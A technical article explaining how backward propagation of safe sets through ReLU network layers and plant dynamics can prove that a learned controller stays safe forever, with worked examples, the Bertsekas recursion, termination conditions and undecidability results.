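# Backward propagation of safe sets for proving that a learned controller always stays safe

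## What it means for a learned controller to be always safe

A controller is a rule that reads the condition of a machine or process and returns a command, such as how far to turn a wheel or how much of a drug to give. Engineers now often train a neural network to act as the controller, mostly where the plant (the system under control) is too nonlinear for classical design methods to work well. Song, Wang and Yang (2026) note in *Toward AI Trustworthiness* that aviation, driving and surgery often require certification, and that an authority will not dare to approve a controller it cannot verify. Such an authority would naturally ask for permanent safety, which means that from a given starting state, the system never enters a condition the authority has ruled out, however long it runs.

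One way to prove that a learned controller always stays safe is to work backward from the allowed outputs. The method finds everything that leads to them through the layers of the network and through the plant, and repeats this until the resulting set of states stops changing. It depends on a few definitions and on distinguishing three claims that are all called safety.

### The plant, the controller and the loop

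The plant may be physical or simulated. Its state is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) models a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The state consists of the wind speed, the car's position and velocity, and the latest sensor reading. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) models a patient on the antibiotic vancomycin. The state includes the drug concentration in the blood, the body temperature and the white blood cell count. The network sets a dose every 12 hours.

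Suppose the plant moves from state x under command u to the state p(x, u), and the controller computes u = π(x). Together they form the closed loop, a single map f(x) = p(x, π(x)) from the present state to the next. Applying f repeatedly gives a trajectory. Time is discrete in this model because a digital controller reads the state at intervals and holds its command in between. The real plant keeps moving between readings, so Song and colleagues bound how far the continuous motion can stray from the sampled states, then check that the proven set, enlarged by that bound, still contains no forbidden state.

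A plant with one number for its state already shows most of the difficulty. Let

next state = 1.5x + u, with u = −1.5 · ReLU(x),

and let the requirement allow the states from −2 to 2. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Without a command, this plant multiplies its state by 1.5 at every step and runs away from zero. The controller cancels the growth exactly when x is positive and does nothing when x is negative. So f(x) = 0 for x ≥ 0, and f(x) = 1.5x for x < 0.

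From x = 1, the command is −1.5, the next state is 0, and the system stays at 0. From x = −1, the command is 0. The state moves to −1.5, which still meets the requirement, and then to −2.25, which violates it.

The controller in this example is a tiny ReLU network. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, writes such a network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies the activation function to every entry, except that the last layer omits the activation. The example has one hidden neuron with weight 1 and bias 0, and an output weight of −1.5. The neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and in each of these two regions the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Large ReLU networks are also affine within each region, but they have vastly more regions. Exact analysis is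 therefore possible in principle, though Everett notes that the general problem is NP-complete and that solving times are often prohibitive for networks of reasonable size.

### Safe sets and preimages

The safe set S contains the states that meet the requirement at the present step. In the example, S is the interval from −2 to 2. A system in S can still leave it later, as happens when the system moves from −2 to −3 in one step.

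A polyhedron is the set of points x that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, written Cx ≤ d for some matrix C and vector d. The interval S is a simple example, described by x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ 2, and a square in the plane can be described by four such inequalities.

The preimage of a set under a map contains every input that the map sends into the set. The map need not have an inverse. The example's controller returns 0 for every x ≤ 0, so the preimage of the single command 0 is an entire half-line of states. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, count this among the main obstacles to pushing sets backward through a network, since a small set of outputs can have an infinitely large preimage. Their other obstacle is that weight matrices are often singular, so that nobody can simply invert the layers one by one. (Exact methods for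 passing sets through layers get around both difficulties without inverting anything.)

### Three claims that go by the name of safety

A controller may be called safe in three senses. Output safety means that its present command lies in the permitted range. Bounded safety means that the system stays in S for the next T steps, and permanent safety means that it stays in S at every future step.

Checking output safety is called open-loop verification in the literature. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) defines the task as showing that, for every input in a stated set, the network's output avoids a stated set of unsafe outputs. Suppose the actuator in the example accepts commands from −3 to 3. The controller's command is in that range whenever −1.5 · max(0, x) ≥ −3, or equivalently x ≤ 2. One preimage computation through the network therefore shows that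 the command is allowed at −100 and at every state in S, including −1, which fails two steps later.

That computation is correct, but it never uses the number 1.5 by which the plant multiplies its state. If we replace the plant with one whose next state is 0.5x + u and keep the same network, the preimage is the same half-line, but now every state in S is permanently safe. (The worst case, x = 2, goes to −2 and then shrinks towards zero.) The network check therefore gives the same result for a system that is safe from everywhere in S and for one that fails from half of it. No analysis of the network alone can distinguish the two, so proving an always-property, a requirement that must hold at every step, also requires the plant's next-state map. Sirman and colleagues raise the same objection in their medical setting, where network verifiers treat the network in isolation and cannot account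 for how doses build up in the body over time.

A condition on a single call of the network can guarantee permanent safety, but only together with a separate proof that the condition and the plant's dynamics keep the system safe at every later step. Sirman and colleagues require the present concentration plus the peak contribution of the proposed dose to stay under the toxic limit. Daggitt and colleagues require that, whenever the car's two latest sensor readings are at most 3.25 in absolute value, the network's output plus twice the new reading minus the old one stays below 1.25 in absolute value. The car then never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor errs by at most 0.25. Both teams needed such a proof, and both had to take the plant into account when they wrote their conditions.

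Bounded safety does depend on the plant. In the example, f(x) lies in S exactly when x ≥ −4/3, so the states of S that remain in S after one step are those from −4/3 to 2, including −1. *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a time horizon T in its definition of a neural feedback system and specifies unsafe states for steps 0 to T. A bounded guarantee may be enough for a parking manoeuvre, but a course of treatment or a car on an open road has no obvious T. Raising T also makes verification harder because, as Everett explains, the network's outputs influence its own next inputs, so any overestimate of the outputs compounds over time. Daggitt and colleagues report that tools that analyse the network and plant together are usually limited to bounded horizons and that their performance degrades rapidly as the horizon grows.

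The table applies the three claims to four starting states of the example.

| Starting state | Following states | Command between −3 and 3? | First step outside S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, … | yes | never |
| −0.01 | −0.015, −0.0225, … | yes | 14th |
| −1 | −1.5, −2.25, … | yes | 2nd |
| −1.5 | −2.25, … | yes | 1st |

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states, has a standard notation for permanent safety. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain that its "always" operator requires a condition to be true now and at all later times. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues (2025), in *pyspect*, write this out step by step, so that the condition holds now, at the next step, at the one after that, and so on forever. Each step is one application of f.

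### Why simulation cannot settle the matter

The table's second row shows a problem with using tests to establish permanent safety. A simulation from −0.01 stays in S for 13 steps, and one from −0.000001 stays for 35 steps and leaves at the 36th. For any test length T, a negative starting state closer to zero than 2/1.5^T passes the whole test and violates the requirement afterwards.

Mitchell observes in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that simulation is usually used to disprove safety, since one bad trajectory is enough, while a proof must account for all trajectories from infinitely many starting states. Manganaris and colleagues call the search for a counterexample falsification, and class it among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification.

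The run from x = 1 does prove that the trajectory from that one starting state stays at 0 forever once it gets there, because f(0) = 0. But the proof relies on this property of f, which holds for all time. The simulation only happened to reach a state where the property was easy to notice.

### Invariant sets

The same reasoning works for whole sets. An invariant set is a set that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. In the example, the interval from 0 to 2 is invariant because f sends all of it to 0. Song and colleagues prove that if f sends every state of a set I back into I, then I is invariant, since the same argument applies again from each new state. If I also lies inside S, every state in I is permanently safe. This replaces an endless sequence of requirements with one condition on a single step, but that condition covers infinitely many states, so checking it requires computation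 with sets.

The largest invariant set inside S is called the maximal invariant set, and it consists of exactly the permanently safe states. These states form an invariant set because the successor of a permanently safe state is also permanently safe, and every invariant set inside S contains only permanently safe states. In the example, the maximal invariant set is the interval from 0 to 2, because every negative state grows in magnitude by half at each step until it passes −2. Control theorists developed the backward recursion for finding this set in general long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

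The states that a given controller keeps safe are easily confused with the states from which *some* admissible choice of commands can keep the constraints satisfied for all future time. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) concerns the second set. With commands between −3 and 3, the choice u = −1.5x takes any state in S straight to 0, so all of S is controlled invariant. The controller in the example keeps only half of S safe. It does not keep the plant safe from −1, for instance, although other commands could.

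### Working forward and working backward

Forward analysis computes which states the system can reach from a given set of starting states, and backward analysis computes which states lead to a given target. In the example, the starting states from −1 to 1 move into the interval from −1.5 to 0 after one step and from −2.25 to 0 after two, so some start is bad, but the intervals do not show which. Going backward from the violation x < −2 gives x < −4/3 one step earlier and x < −8/9 two steps earlier, so the bad starts are those from −1 up to −8/9. In a case from Rober and colleagues, a robot passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A forward method that encloses all the robot's possible positions in one convex set also encloses the obstacle and raises a false alarm, while the backward sets do not overlap the starting region and so certify safety. Mitchell proves that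 with exact sets, both directions agree over a bounded horizon for systems with no input left to choose. He also warns that backward computation is more likely to run into numerical instability, especially in strongly contracting systems, where forward methods work best.

### Inner and outer approximation

Exact sets often cannot be computed, and the direction of an approximation's error then matters more than its size. An inner approximation lies inside the true set, and an outer approximation contains it. In the example, the interval from 0.5 to 1.5 is an inner approximation of the set of permanently safe states, and the interval from −0.5 to 2 is an outer one. Using the inner approximation as a certificate rejects some permanently safe starting states, such as 0.2. Using the outer one would accept −0.5, which leaves S at its fourth step.

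When the computation targets the dangerous states instead, the approximation must err in the opposite direction to be safe. Rober and colleagues compute backprojection sets, the states that the given controller drives into a target such as an obstacle. They require outer approximations because an inner one may miss some of the states that reach the target. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues warn that mixing inner and outer approximations in a longer calculation can falsely add trajectories to the result or remove them.

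An inner approximation of the maximal invariant set need not be invariant itself. For example, every state from 0.5 to 1.5 is permanently safe, but f sends them all to 0, which is outside that interval. The interval fails the one-step check of Song and colleagues, so failing that check does not mean a set contains unsafe states.

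## The backward recursion before neural networks, 1971 to 1999

The one-step check of Song and colleagues tests a proposed set but does not help find one. Control theorists worked out how to find such sets in the early 1970s.

Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, considered a plant whose disturbances are unknown except for their bounds. They asked from which starting states a controller can keep the system inside a "target tube", a sequence of allowed sets of states, one for each time step up to a last step N. They treated the disturbance as the choice of an opponent who sees each command first, and they solved this game backward from step N. Their method trims the set allowed at step N by a margin for the worst disturbance, finds the states from which some command leads into the trimmed set, and keeps those that the tube also allows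 at step N − 1. This leaves a problem one step shorter, to which the same operation applies. For linear plants with polyhedral constraints, every set in this calculation is a polyhedron.

A tube that allows the same set S at every step expresses an always-property cut off at step N. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, removed the cut-off. For a fixed controller and no disturbance, his recursion reads

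K(0) = S,

K(k+1) = S ∩ f⁻¹(K(k)).

Here f⁻¹(K(k)) is the preimage of K(k) under the closed loop, so each round keeps the states of S whose next state was kept in the previous round. Gilbert and Tan's 1991 paper on maximal output admissible sets later gave conditions under which the recursion stops for linear systems. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveyed the subject with 178 references.

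Computer scientists arrived at the same operation by reasoning about programs. In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra introduced the weakest precondition of a statement, the least demanding requirement on the current state that guarantees the statement will finish with a given condition true. For the assignment x := f(x) and the condition "x lies in A", the weakest precondition is that f(x) lies in A, and the states that meet it are the preimage f⁻¹(A). A closed loop is a program that repeats this assignment forever.

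A state is permanently safe exactly when it lies in S and its successor is permanently safe, so the set Z of permanently safe states satisfies Z = S ∩ f⁻¹(Z). This equation can have several solutions. In the running example, where f(x) = 0 for x ≥ 0, f(x) = 1.5x for x < 0 and S is the interval from −2 to 2, the solutions are the interval [0, 2] and the empty set. The permanently safe states form the largest solution, which logicians call the greatest fixpoint. This is why the recursion starts from all of S and removes states.

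### What each set contains

K(k) contains exactly the states from which the system stays in S now and for the next k steps. This is true of K(0) = S. If it is true of K(k), then it is also true of K(k+1), because x belongs to K(k+1) exactly when x is in S and the system stays in S at f(x) and for the k steps after it, which are the next k + 1 steps from x.

A larger k only adds requirements, so K(k+1) always lies inside K(k). If the two sets are equal, f sends every state in K(k) back into K(k), so K(k) is an invariant set inside S. It is the maximal one, because a permanently safe state meets the requirement for every number of steps and the recursion never discards it. All later rounds return the same set.

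K(k+1) always lies inside K(k), so only the reverse inclusion needs checking, as Raković and Villanueva (2017) point out in *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set*. In terms of trajectories, this means checking whether k safe steps guarantee one more. The same implication underlies k-induction, which never constructs the sets. The recursion also ends if K(k) is empty, in which case no state is permanently safe.

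If the engineer stops before the check succeeds, K(k) guarantees safety for only k steps. In the running example, K(13) contains the state −0.01, which leaves S at step 14.

### Two loops worked through

For the running example, the state x stays in S for one step if x ≥ −4/3. Each further round multiplies the left end by 2/3, because f multiplies negative states by 3/2, while the right end never moves. Hence

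K(k) = [−2(2/3)^k, 2].

These intervals approach [0, 2], but every one of them contains negative states, all of which are unsafe. The check K(k) = K(k+1) fails at every k, although the difference between successive intervals soon becomes tiny. At k = 30 the left end is about −0.00001. A computer that ignored differences of that size would stop and certify some unsafe states, so approximate iteration needs additional conditions to prevent this.

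The second loop has two state variables and a controller with two hidden neurons. Writing x1' and x2' for the next values,

x1' = x2,

x2' = −0.5 · ReLU(x1) + 0.25 · ReLU(−x1),

and the requirement is |x1| ≤ 1. It places no limit on x2, so S is an infinite strip. One step later the first variable equals the present x2, which must therefore also lie between −1 and 1, and K(1) is the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. From any state in this square, x1' stays between −1 and 1 and x2' lies between −0.5 and 0.25. So f maps the square into itself, K(2) = K(1), and the recursion has found the maximal invariant set after a single cut. From the corner (1, 1), for instance, the system moves to (1, −0.5), then to (−0.5, −0.5), then to (−0.5, 0.125), and continues to shrink towards zero.

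Both loops are piecewise affine with one kink each. The important difference is that small states shrink in the two-variable loop, while small negative states grow in the running example.

The safe set [0, 2] in the running example depends on there being no disturbance. If the next state is instead f(x) + w, where w can take any value between −0.25 and 0.25 at each step, then no starting state is safe. Following Bertsekas and Rhodes, we trim each target by 0.25 at both ends before taking the preimage. The left end then moves from −2 to −1.167, −0.611 and −0.241 in three rounds. In the fourth round f(x) would have to be at least 0.009, which is impossible because f never returns a positive number. So K(4) is empty and the recursion stops, whereas without the disturbance it never did. Even from zero, four disturbances of −0.25 in a row take the system to −2.03, which is below the limit of −2.

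### Proved, refuted or undecided

Users usually want a guarantee for a particular set X0 of starting states. If the recursion has stopped and X0 lies inside the final K(k), every state in X0 is permanently safe. If some state in X0 lies outside K(k), whether or not the recursion has stopped, that state is a counterexample, and running the loop from it shows a violation within k steps. For the two-variable loop, suppose X0 allows x2 up to 1.2. Then (0, 1.2) lies outside K(1), and the next value of x1 is 1.2.

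The remaining possibility is that X0 lies inside K(k) but the sets are still shrinking. If X0 is unsafe, the recursion will eventually detect the violation, because every violation happens at some finite step. With X0 = [−0.01, 1] in the running example, it detects the violation at k = 14. A safe X0 can remain undecided forever, as [0.5, 1] does in the same example. Its safety is still easy to prove, because the formula for K(k) suggests the limit [0, 2], which contains [0.5, 1] and which we already know to be invariant. An endless recursion therefore means only that the recursion will not prove safety on its own.

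The backward recursion can take hours even when it terminates. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) trained a ReLU network to model the motion of a pendulum driven by a motor with limited torque. They then used an existing toolbox to shrink the full range of angles and speeds to the set within which some choice of torque can keep the pendulum. The recursion terminated after 61 steps and 10 hours, and the final set consists of 958 polyhedra in three disconnected pieces. Stopping at step 50 would have given a 50-step guarantee but no invariant set.

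### The infinite limit, and the trouble with choosing commands

When the recursion never stops, the natural candidate for the maximal invariant set is the intersection of all the K(k), the set of states that no round removes. For a fixed controller, this is always correct. A state in the intersection stays in S for k steps for every k, and since each state has only one trajectory, that trajectory stays in S forever. Algebraically, preimages commute with intersections, since f(x) lies in the intersection of the K(k) exactly when it lies in each of them. The argument requires neither continuity nor a bounded S. It also holds with a disturbance, because the order of "for every disturbance" and "for every k" can be swapped.

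Bertsekas studied a harder problem, because his controller was not fixed. He wanted the states from which *some* choice of commands keeps the system in S forever, and the intersection of the sets K(k) can include states where no such choice exists. For example, let the next state be 2x + u, let S be the interval from 0 to 1, and let the command u be any number greater than 0 and at most 1. The system can stay in S for one step if 2x + u ≤ 1 for some allowed u, which is possible when x < 1/2. It can stay for two steps when x < 1/4, and in general K(k) is the interval from 0 up to, but not including, 1/2^k. The only state in all these sets is 0. But every command moves the system off 0, after which the state more than doubles at each step until it leaves S.

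Starting from 0, the controller can keep the state in the region for any number of steps k fixed in advance by making its first command small enough, but no single command works for every k. Having a suitable command for each k is therefore a weaker condition than having one command that works for all k. The two conditions are equivalent when the controller is fixed, because there is no command to choose. Bertsekas constructed his own scalar example with the same defect. In one version, the intersection is non-empty although no state can remain in the region forever.

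His remedy is to require compactness, which in ordinary finite-dimensional space means that a set is closed (contains its boundary) and bounded. Consider, for each k, the pairs of a state in S and a permitted command that together lead into K(k). If these sets of pairs are compact and non-empty from some k onwards, the intersection of the K(k) is the correct answer. For a state in the intersection, the commands that lead into K(k) form a nested sequence of non-empty compact sets as k grows. Such a sequence always has a point in common, which here is a command that works for every k. In the small example it is enough to permit u = 0, which closes the set of commands and keeps the system at 0. Bertsekas shows that the condition holds, for example, when the plant is continuous, the disturbance adds to its next state, and S and the set of commands are compact.

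Compactness matters only for the limit. If K(k+1) = K(k) at some finite k, every state in K(k) has a command that keeps the next state in K(k), so the controller can keep the system there forever. Bertsekas also proved that if some control law, even one that changes with time, keeps the system in S forever, then a time-invariant law does too. A trained network π(x) with fixed weights is a time-invariant law, although training may fail to find one that keeps the system in S.

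### Growing from a seed

An engineer often knows a small invariant set already, such as a resting point of the loop or a neighbourhood around it. The recursion can then run outwards from this seed. Let L(0) be an invariant set inside S, and let

L(k+1) = S ∩ f⁻¹(L(k)).

The formula is the same as before except for the starting set, but now every intermediate set is a certificate. L(1) contains the seed L(0), because f sends each state of the seed back into the seed. Since f sends every state of L(1) into L(0), which is part of L(1), L(1) is also invariant. The same argument applies to L(2) and all later sets. The intersection with S is necessary because a state outside S may lead into the seed.

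In the running example, the single state 0 is a seed because f(0) = 0. The first round of growing gives all states of S that f sends to 0, which form the interval [0, 2], and the second round adds nothing. Growing therefore finds this set in one round, while shrinking gets closer to it every round but never reaches it. Shrinking is faster for the two-variable loop, where it takes one round and growing from the square |x1| ≤ 0.25, |x2| ≤ 0.25 takes four. In the table, each two-variable set lists the range of x1 and then the range of x2.

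| Round | Running example, shrinking from S | Running example, growing from 0 | Two-variable loop, shrinking from S | Two-variable loop, growing from a small square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−2, 2] | {0} | [−1, 1] × all x2 | [−0.25, 0.25] × [−0.25, 0.25] |
| 1 | [−1.333, 2] | [0, 2], final | [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], final | [−1, 0.5] × [−0.25, 0.25] |
| 2 | [−0.889, 2] | | | [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5] |
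| 3 | [−0.593, 2] | | | [−1, 1] × [−1, 0.5] |
| 4 | [−0.395, 2], never final | | | [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], final |

Vincent and Schwager grow sets in this way for a network trained to imitate the time-reversed van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system. They find a stable resting point, compute a small polyhedral starting set around it with older methods for linear systems, and take preimages for up to 30 steps. The set is invariant after every step, so they could have stopped at any of them.

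Growing can miss safe states, because it finds only those that reach the seed while staying in S, and a state can stay safe forever without reaching the seed. If the system never moves, so that f(x) = x, all of S is invariant and shrinking stops immediately, but a seed never grows. The pendulum is a more realistic example. In the two outer pieces of its invariant set, the motor is too weak to swing the pendulum back upright, so a seed confined to the upright position would never expand into them.

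An unsafe seed set invalidates the proof for every set grown from it, so the seed needs a separate proof. Bertsekas had already shown how to find safe seeds for linear plants. If some linear feedback stabilises the plant, and the range of permitted commands is large enough relative to the disturbance, there are ellipsoids in which a linear controller can hold the state forever. He computes them with a Riccati-type matrix recursion, which is routine in control engineering and does not involve shrinking S.

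### When shrinking must stop

Gilbert and Tan considered linear systems in which the next state is Ax for a fixed matrix A, and the output y = Cx must stay in a set Y. Their maximal output admissible set contains all starting states whose outputs stay in Y forever. They call this set finitely determined if keeping the output in Y for some fixed number of steps guarantees that it stays there forever, which happens exactly when the recursion stops.

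They proved that it stops if four conditions hold. The matrix A must be asymptotically stable, so that every trajectory decays to zero. The system must be observable, meaning that the outputs over a finite stretch of time determine the state. Y must be bounded, and zero must lie in its interior.

The proof uses each condition. If the system is observable and Y is bounded, the states that stay admissible for a few steps form a bounded set, even if the requirement at first leaves some state variables free, as in the two-variable loop above. Stability then drives the outputs from all these states towards zero at a common rate. Since zero is interior to Y, after some fixed number of steps every output is small enough to lie in Y. Further rounds of the recursion add only requirements that the remaining states already meet.

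Without the condition on zero, the recursion may never end. One example is the system x1' = 0.5 · x1 + x2 and x2' = 0.5 · x2, with x1 required to stay between 0 and 1. This system is stable, and its output x1 determines the state within two steps. After k steps x1 has become (x1 + 2k · x2)/2^k, which is non-negative only if x2 ≥ −x1/(2k). This bound tightens as k grows. The state with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1/(2k) meets the constraint for k steps and violates it at the next, so the recursion never ends. All trajectories go to zero, but some approach it along the edge of the permitted range.

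Bounded disturbances can similarly make the admissible set of a linear system require infinitely many inequalities, as Ossareh and Kolmanovsky note in *Complexity bounds for the maximal admissible set of LTI systems with disturbances*. The usual remedy is to tighten the steady-state requirement slightly, which gives an inner approximation with a finite description.

The stability argument extends beyond linear systems. Raković and Villanueva prove termination for polynomial dynamics on a closed and bounded S when a stable resting point lies in the interior of S and every state in S eventually converges to it. In their numerical example, a polynomial system with two state variables, the recursion stopped on the third iteration for each of three shapes of S. The sets become harder to describe with each round. Every round composes f with itself once more, so the number of polynomial inequalities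 grows linearly with k and their degree grows exponentially.

Their termination argument requires only continuity, so it also covers a continuous plant controlled by a ReLU network. A stable resting point in the interior of S has an invariant neighbourhood inside S. Every trajectory from S eventually enters this neighbourhood, and because S is closed and bounded, some number N of steps is enough for all of them. A state that stays in S for N steps therefore stays in S forever, and the recursion stops by round N.

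Convergence from all of S is a strong assumption for an unverified controller, and the running example violates it on half of S. It is enough that some K(m) is closed and bounded and that every state in it converges. The two-variable loop meets this weaker condition at m = 1, although its S is an infinite strip. But using the theorem still requires a proof that every state in K(m) converges, which is a claim about infinitely many unending trajectories. Running the recursion and checking whether it stops requires no such proof.

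### Why no condition covers every piecewise-affine loop

Results from the early 1990s rule out an algorithm that settles permanent safety for every piecewise-affine loop, including unstable ones. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a finite recurrent neural network with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Their neurons apply a function that is 0 below 0, equal to its input between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. This function is ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), so a ReLU network can compute each update of their network. *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon, 1994) showed that piecewise-linear maps can simulate any Turing machine with only two state variables.

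Such simulations store the machine's memory tape in the digits of two numbers, one for the symbols to the left of the reading head and one for the symbols to the right. When the head moves one place, one number loses its leading digit and the other gains a new one. Each of these operations multiplies the number by a constant and adds another constant. The constants depend on the symbol under the head and on the machine's internal state, so the map uses separate pieces to apply different constants.

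The halting problem, deciding whether a given machine ever finishes, then reduces to deciding permanent safety. If one state variable stays at 0 while the machine runs and becomes 1 when it halts, and S is the set of states where this variable is at most 1/2, then the starting state is permanently safe exactly when the machine never halts. Turing proved that no algorithm decides halting for all machines and inputs, so no algorithm decides permanent safety for all piecewise-affine loops.

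The difficulty arises even for a single loop. If the loop simulates a universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape, the map f and the set S are fixed and only the starting state varies. The recursion cannot stop for this loop. If it did, the final K(k) would be a finite union of polyhedra with rational coefficients, and checking whether a starting state belongs to it would solve the halting problem. The limit cannot be written as such a union either, so it cannot be guessed as [0, 2] was in the running example.

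These theorems concern exact arithmetic and methods that must answer every case. They do not show that any particular trained controller is hard to verify, and they do not conflict with the conditions of Gilbert and Tan, which select a class of systems too well behaved to simulate a computer. For piecewise-affine loops and polyhedral S, safety over a fixed number of steps remains decidable, as does the check K(k) = K(k+1) for any given k. The recursion also eventually detects every unsafe starting state. The low-dimensional result holds for two state variables but does not extend to one, where Koiran and colleagues find that the simulation needs more complicated maps, such as piecewise-monotone ones. The endless recursion in the running example is therefore caused by one unstable point, not by undecidability.

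In 1999, Blondel and Tsitsiklis showed that basic problems about stability and controllability are either undecidable or NP-hard for simple classes of nonlinear systems, including systems that apply one linear map on each side of a plane. These results concern whether trajectories converge and whether commands can steer them, not whether a fixed loop stays in S. They matter here mainly because the termination theorems assume stability, which can be as hard to establish as safety.

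On a real digital computer the state has finitely many values, so the problem becomes decidable. Bertsekas observes that with finitely many states and commands, the recursion always reaches the right set in finitely many rounds. Each round that changes anything removes at least one state, so the number of states in S bounds the number of rounds. But two 32-bit numbers already give about 1.8 × 10^19 states, too many for any computer to go through one at a time. A practical method has to move whole regions backward at once, including through the layers of the network.

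## Exact propagation through network layers, 2019 to 2025

We can split each hidden layer of a ReLU network into an affine layer, which applies the weights and biases, and a ReLU layer. A polyhedron has a simple preimage under each, so a program can carry a set of allowed outputs back to the inputs one layer at a time.

### The two layer rules

Suppose an affine layer computes y = Wx + b, and the target is the polyhedron {y : Hy ≤ h}. An input x leads into the target exactly when H(Wx + b) ≤ h. Moving the constant to the right-hand side gives the preimage

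{x : HWx ≤ h − Hb}.

This is also a polyhedron, with as many inequalities as the target. The rule multiplies by W without inverting it, so W can be singular or non-square.

For a ReLU layer, take one activation pattern at a time, that is, one choice of which neurons are on and which are off. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. As long as the pattern holds, ReLU(z) = Dz, which is linear. The inputs that have this pattern and lead into {a : Ha ≤ h} therefore form the polyhedron

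{z : HDz ≤ h, with z_i ≥ 0 if neuron i is on and z_i ≤ 0 if it is off}.

The full preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all 2^n patterns of a layer with n neurons. If the target is a union of polyhedra, the program can treat each polyhedron separately, because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages.

In *The inverse problem for neural networks*, Forets and Schilling (2023) work through a two-neuron layer. The target, 0 ≤ −0.46 · a1 + 0.32 · a2 ≤ 1, is an infinite band in the plane. The four patterns give the following pieces.

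| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Piece of the preimage |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | the part of the band where z1 and z2 are both positive |
| off | on | z1 ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ z2 ≤ 3.125 |
| on | off | empty |
| off | off | z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the whole quadrant |

When both neurons are off, the layer outputs (0, 0) whatever the input, so the program only has to check whether that point lies in the target. If it does, the entire quadrant belongs to the preimage, and otherwise none of it does.

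All three non-empty pieces extend to infinity. An off neuron always has this effect if nothing else limits its input, since making a negative number more negative does not change the output. Rank-deficient weights are another cause. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, then x and x + tv give the same output for every t, so the preimage contains a line through each of its points. The computation still works because a list of inequalities can describe an unbounded polyhedron, which a list of corner points alone cannot. The backward recursion then intersects the preimage with S, which removes any states that are not permitted.

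### Adding the plant

The recursion needs preimages under the whole closed loop. Suppose the plant is linear, with next state Ax + Bu. Wherever the controller's activation pattern stays fixed, the controller is an affine function u = Cx + d, so the next state is (A + BC)x + Bd and the affine rule applies directly. The term Ax bypasses the network, as in a skip connection. In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret (2020) derive the corresponding formula for residual blocks, which add a block's input to its output.

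Software that accepts only plain sequences of layers can carry the state through the hidden layers instead. Every number satisfies x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so two extra neurons per state variable in each hidden layer deliver the state unchanged to the end. In the running example, where the plant computes 1.5x + u and the controller returns u = −1.5 · ReLU(x), this gives

1.5x + u = 1.5 · ReLU(x) − 1.5 · ReLU(−x) − 1.5 · ReLU(x) = −1.5 · ReLU(−x).

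The controller cancels one of the two carrying neurons, and the closed loop becomes a network with a single hidden neuron.

Neurons that carry a variable through a layer can also create unnecessary pieces. In the two-variable loop, carrying x2 through the hidden layer splits the plane along x2 = 0, although the loop follows the same formula on both sides. If we know that |x2| ≤ 1, we can avoid the split by carrying x2 with the single neuron ReLU(x2 + 1), whose input is never negative, and subtracting 1 afterwards.

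For a nonlinear plant, Vincent and Schwager train a second ReLU network to approximate the plant, then join it to the controller. The exact rules apply to the combined network, but the resulting proof is about the approximation, not the plant itself.

### The running example, layer by layer

The network −1.5 · ReLU(−x) computes z = −x, then a = ReLU(z), then y = −1.5a. The output y must lie in the target set S, so −2 ≤ y ≤ 2. The program undoes the three operations in reverse order.

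At the output layer, the target requires −2 ≤ −1.5a ≤ 2, so −4/3 ≤ a ≤ 4/3. At the ReLU, the "on" pattern gives 0 ≤ z ≤ 4/3. The "off" pattern gives a = 0, which lies in the interval, so every z ≤ 0 qualifies. The union of the two pieces is z ≤ 4/3. The first layer computes z = −x, so the inputs that reach the target are x ≥ −4/3.

The preimage of [−2, 2] is therefore [−4/3, ∞), which is unbounded on the right because the neuron is off for every positive x. Intersecting it with S gives [−4/3, 2], the set K(1) that the recursion produced earlier from the formula for f.

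### Exact preimages of small networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, computed the weakest preconditions, or preimages, of networks restricted to a two-dimensional slice of their inputs. They start with the slice as a single polygon and pass it forward through the network. Whenever a neuron is on at some corners of a polygon and off at others, they cut the polygon along the line where the neuron switches. The network is affine on each of the final polygons, and they compute the preimage of the target set through each affine piece.

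Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this method to ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network receives the distance, angles and speeds of an intruding aircraft and chooses one of five advisories. Sotoudeh and Thakur fixed everything except the intruder's position and, in seconds, computed exactly which advisory the network gives at each position in this slice of the input space. A preimage method based on linear relaxation was still imprecise when they divided the slice into 10,000 parts. The exact map showed that the network advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder, when the intruder was in a band of positions behind and to the left of the aircraft. The map covers only one combination of speeds and headings.

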